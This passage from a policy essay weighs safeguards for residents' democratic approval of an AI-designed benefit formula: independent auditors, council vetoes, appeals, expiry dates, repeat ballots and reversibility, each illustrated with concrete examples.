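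Independence costs money, and it is rarely complete. If the council chooses and pays the organization, its managers have a reason to please the council, which will decide on the next contract. The council may also write the question. A multi-year contract under a cross-party committee would give the organization more freedom, but would make it harder for the city to replace the organization if it did poor work.

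A veto at level 2, on published grounds such as a breach of the minimum income, can protect people whom a popular formula would harm. This again helps with premise (4). But it can weaken premise (1), because a council with broad grounds for a veto can reject anything it dislikes, and residents' approval then decides very little.

The power to amend an approved policy is risky because even a small change can affect how people behave. Suppose residents approve a formula that sharply reduces payments to people who contribute less than half, and the council raises the threshold to 60%. People may respond to the new threshold in ways that neither the AI's training nor the ballot tested. The council should send substantial changes back to the voters, even though this causes another delay.

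A right of appeal repairs a different part of premise (4), the requirement to treat those who lost the vote as equals. Koster and colleagues count HCRM's lack of memory as an advantage for privacy. But suppose a similar rule governed a city, and a cleaner who had paid in fully for nine years broke her leg in the tenth and could contribute little. Her treatment under the rule would be based only on that year's contribution, but an appeal officer could also consider the previous nine years.

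The cleaner would have to give up some privacy to appeal, and the city would have to pay for trained staff. Officers might also decide similar cases differently. If a third of appeals succeeded, residents would be living under a rather different policy from the one they approved, so the city should publish the success rate and treat a high one as a reason to revise the formula.

An expiry date makes it easier to withdraw approval, which is the second half of premise (6). Ovadya and colleagues allow for decisions that bind an authority for a limited period, such as two years. When the period ends, supporters of the formula have to win approval again, whereas without a limit a resident who has changed her mind must persuade officials to reopen a settled question.

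If benefits stop when the policy expires, whoever drafts the replacement can win approval for almost anything, just as the parks director could get more from voters when the fallback was worse. The city should therefore specify a tolerable fallback from the start, such as a return to the previous formula. It would have to keep the old software and records usable, and even then a tenant who signs a three-year lease would not know what she will receive in the third year.

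Repeat votes help with premise (1) as well as premise (6), because they give newcomers a say. Suppose a tenth of the city's adults, chosen at random, leave each year and new arrivals replace them. After five years, only about 59% of the adults will have lived there at the time of the first ballot, and the rest will be subject to a formula they had no chance to vote on.

If an event triggers the ballot automatically, as at level 4, a council that expects to lose cannot put it off. But the same trigger might force a vote on benefits in the middle of a recession, when claimants most need to know what they will be paid. Frequent ballots also take up a lot of voters' time, and people with the strongest views may be the ones who keep turning up. If support stays near 50%, the formula may change back and forth. The city could require 55% to change it, but that would favor whichever formula was adopted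 first.

A legal right to reverse a policy can also become useless in practice. After ten years, landlords may have set their rents by the new formula, and the staff who understood the old one may have retired. Residents could still vote to go back, but the city might need years to do it.

The best time to deal with this is before the formula spreads. Ovadya and colleagues warn that taking on too much democratic reform at once can backfire. A city could begin with a one-year trial in one district. Some claimants would unfairly receive less than people in the same position across the road, but the old formula would still be running everywhere else, so the district could return to it if residents disliked the new one.
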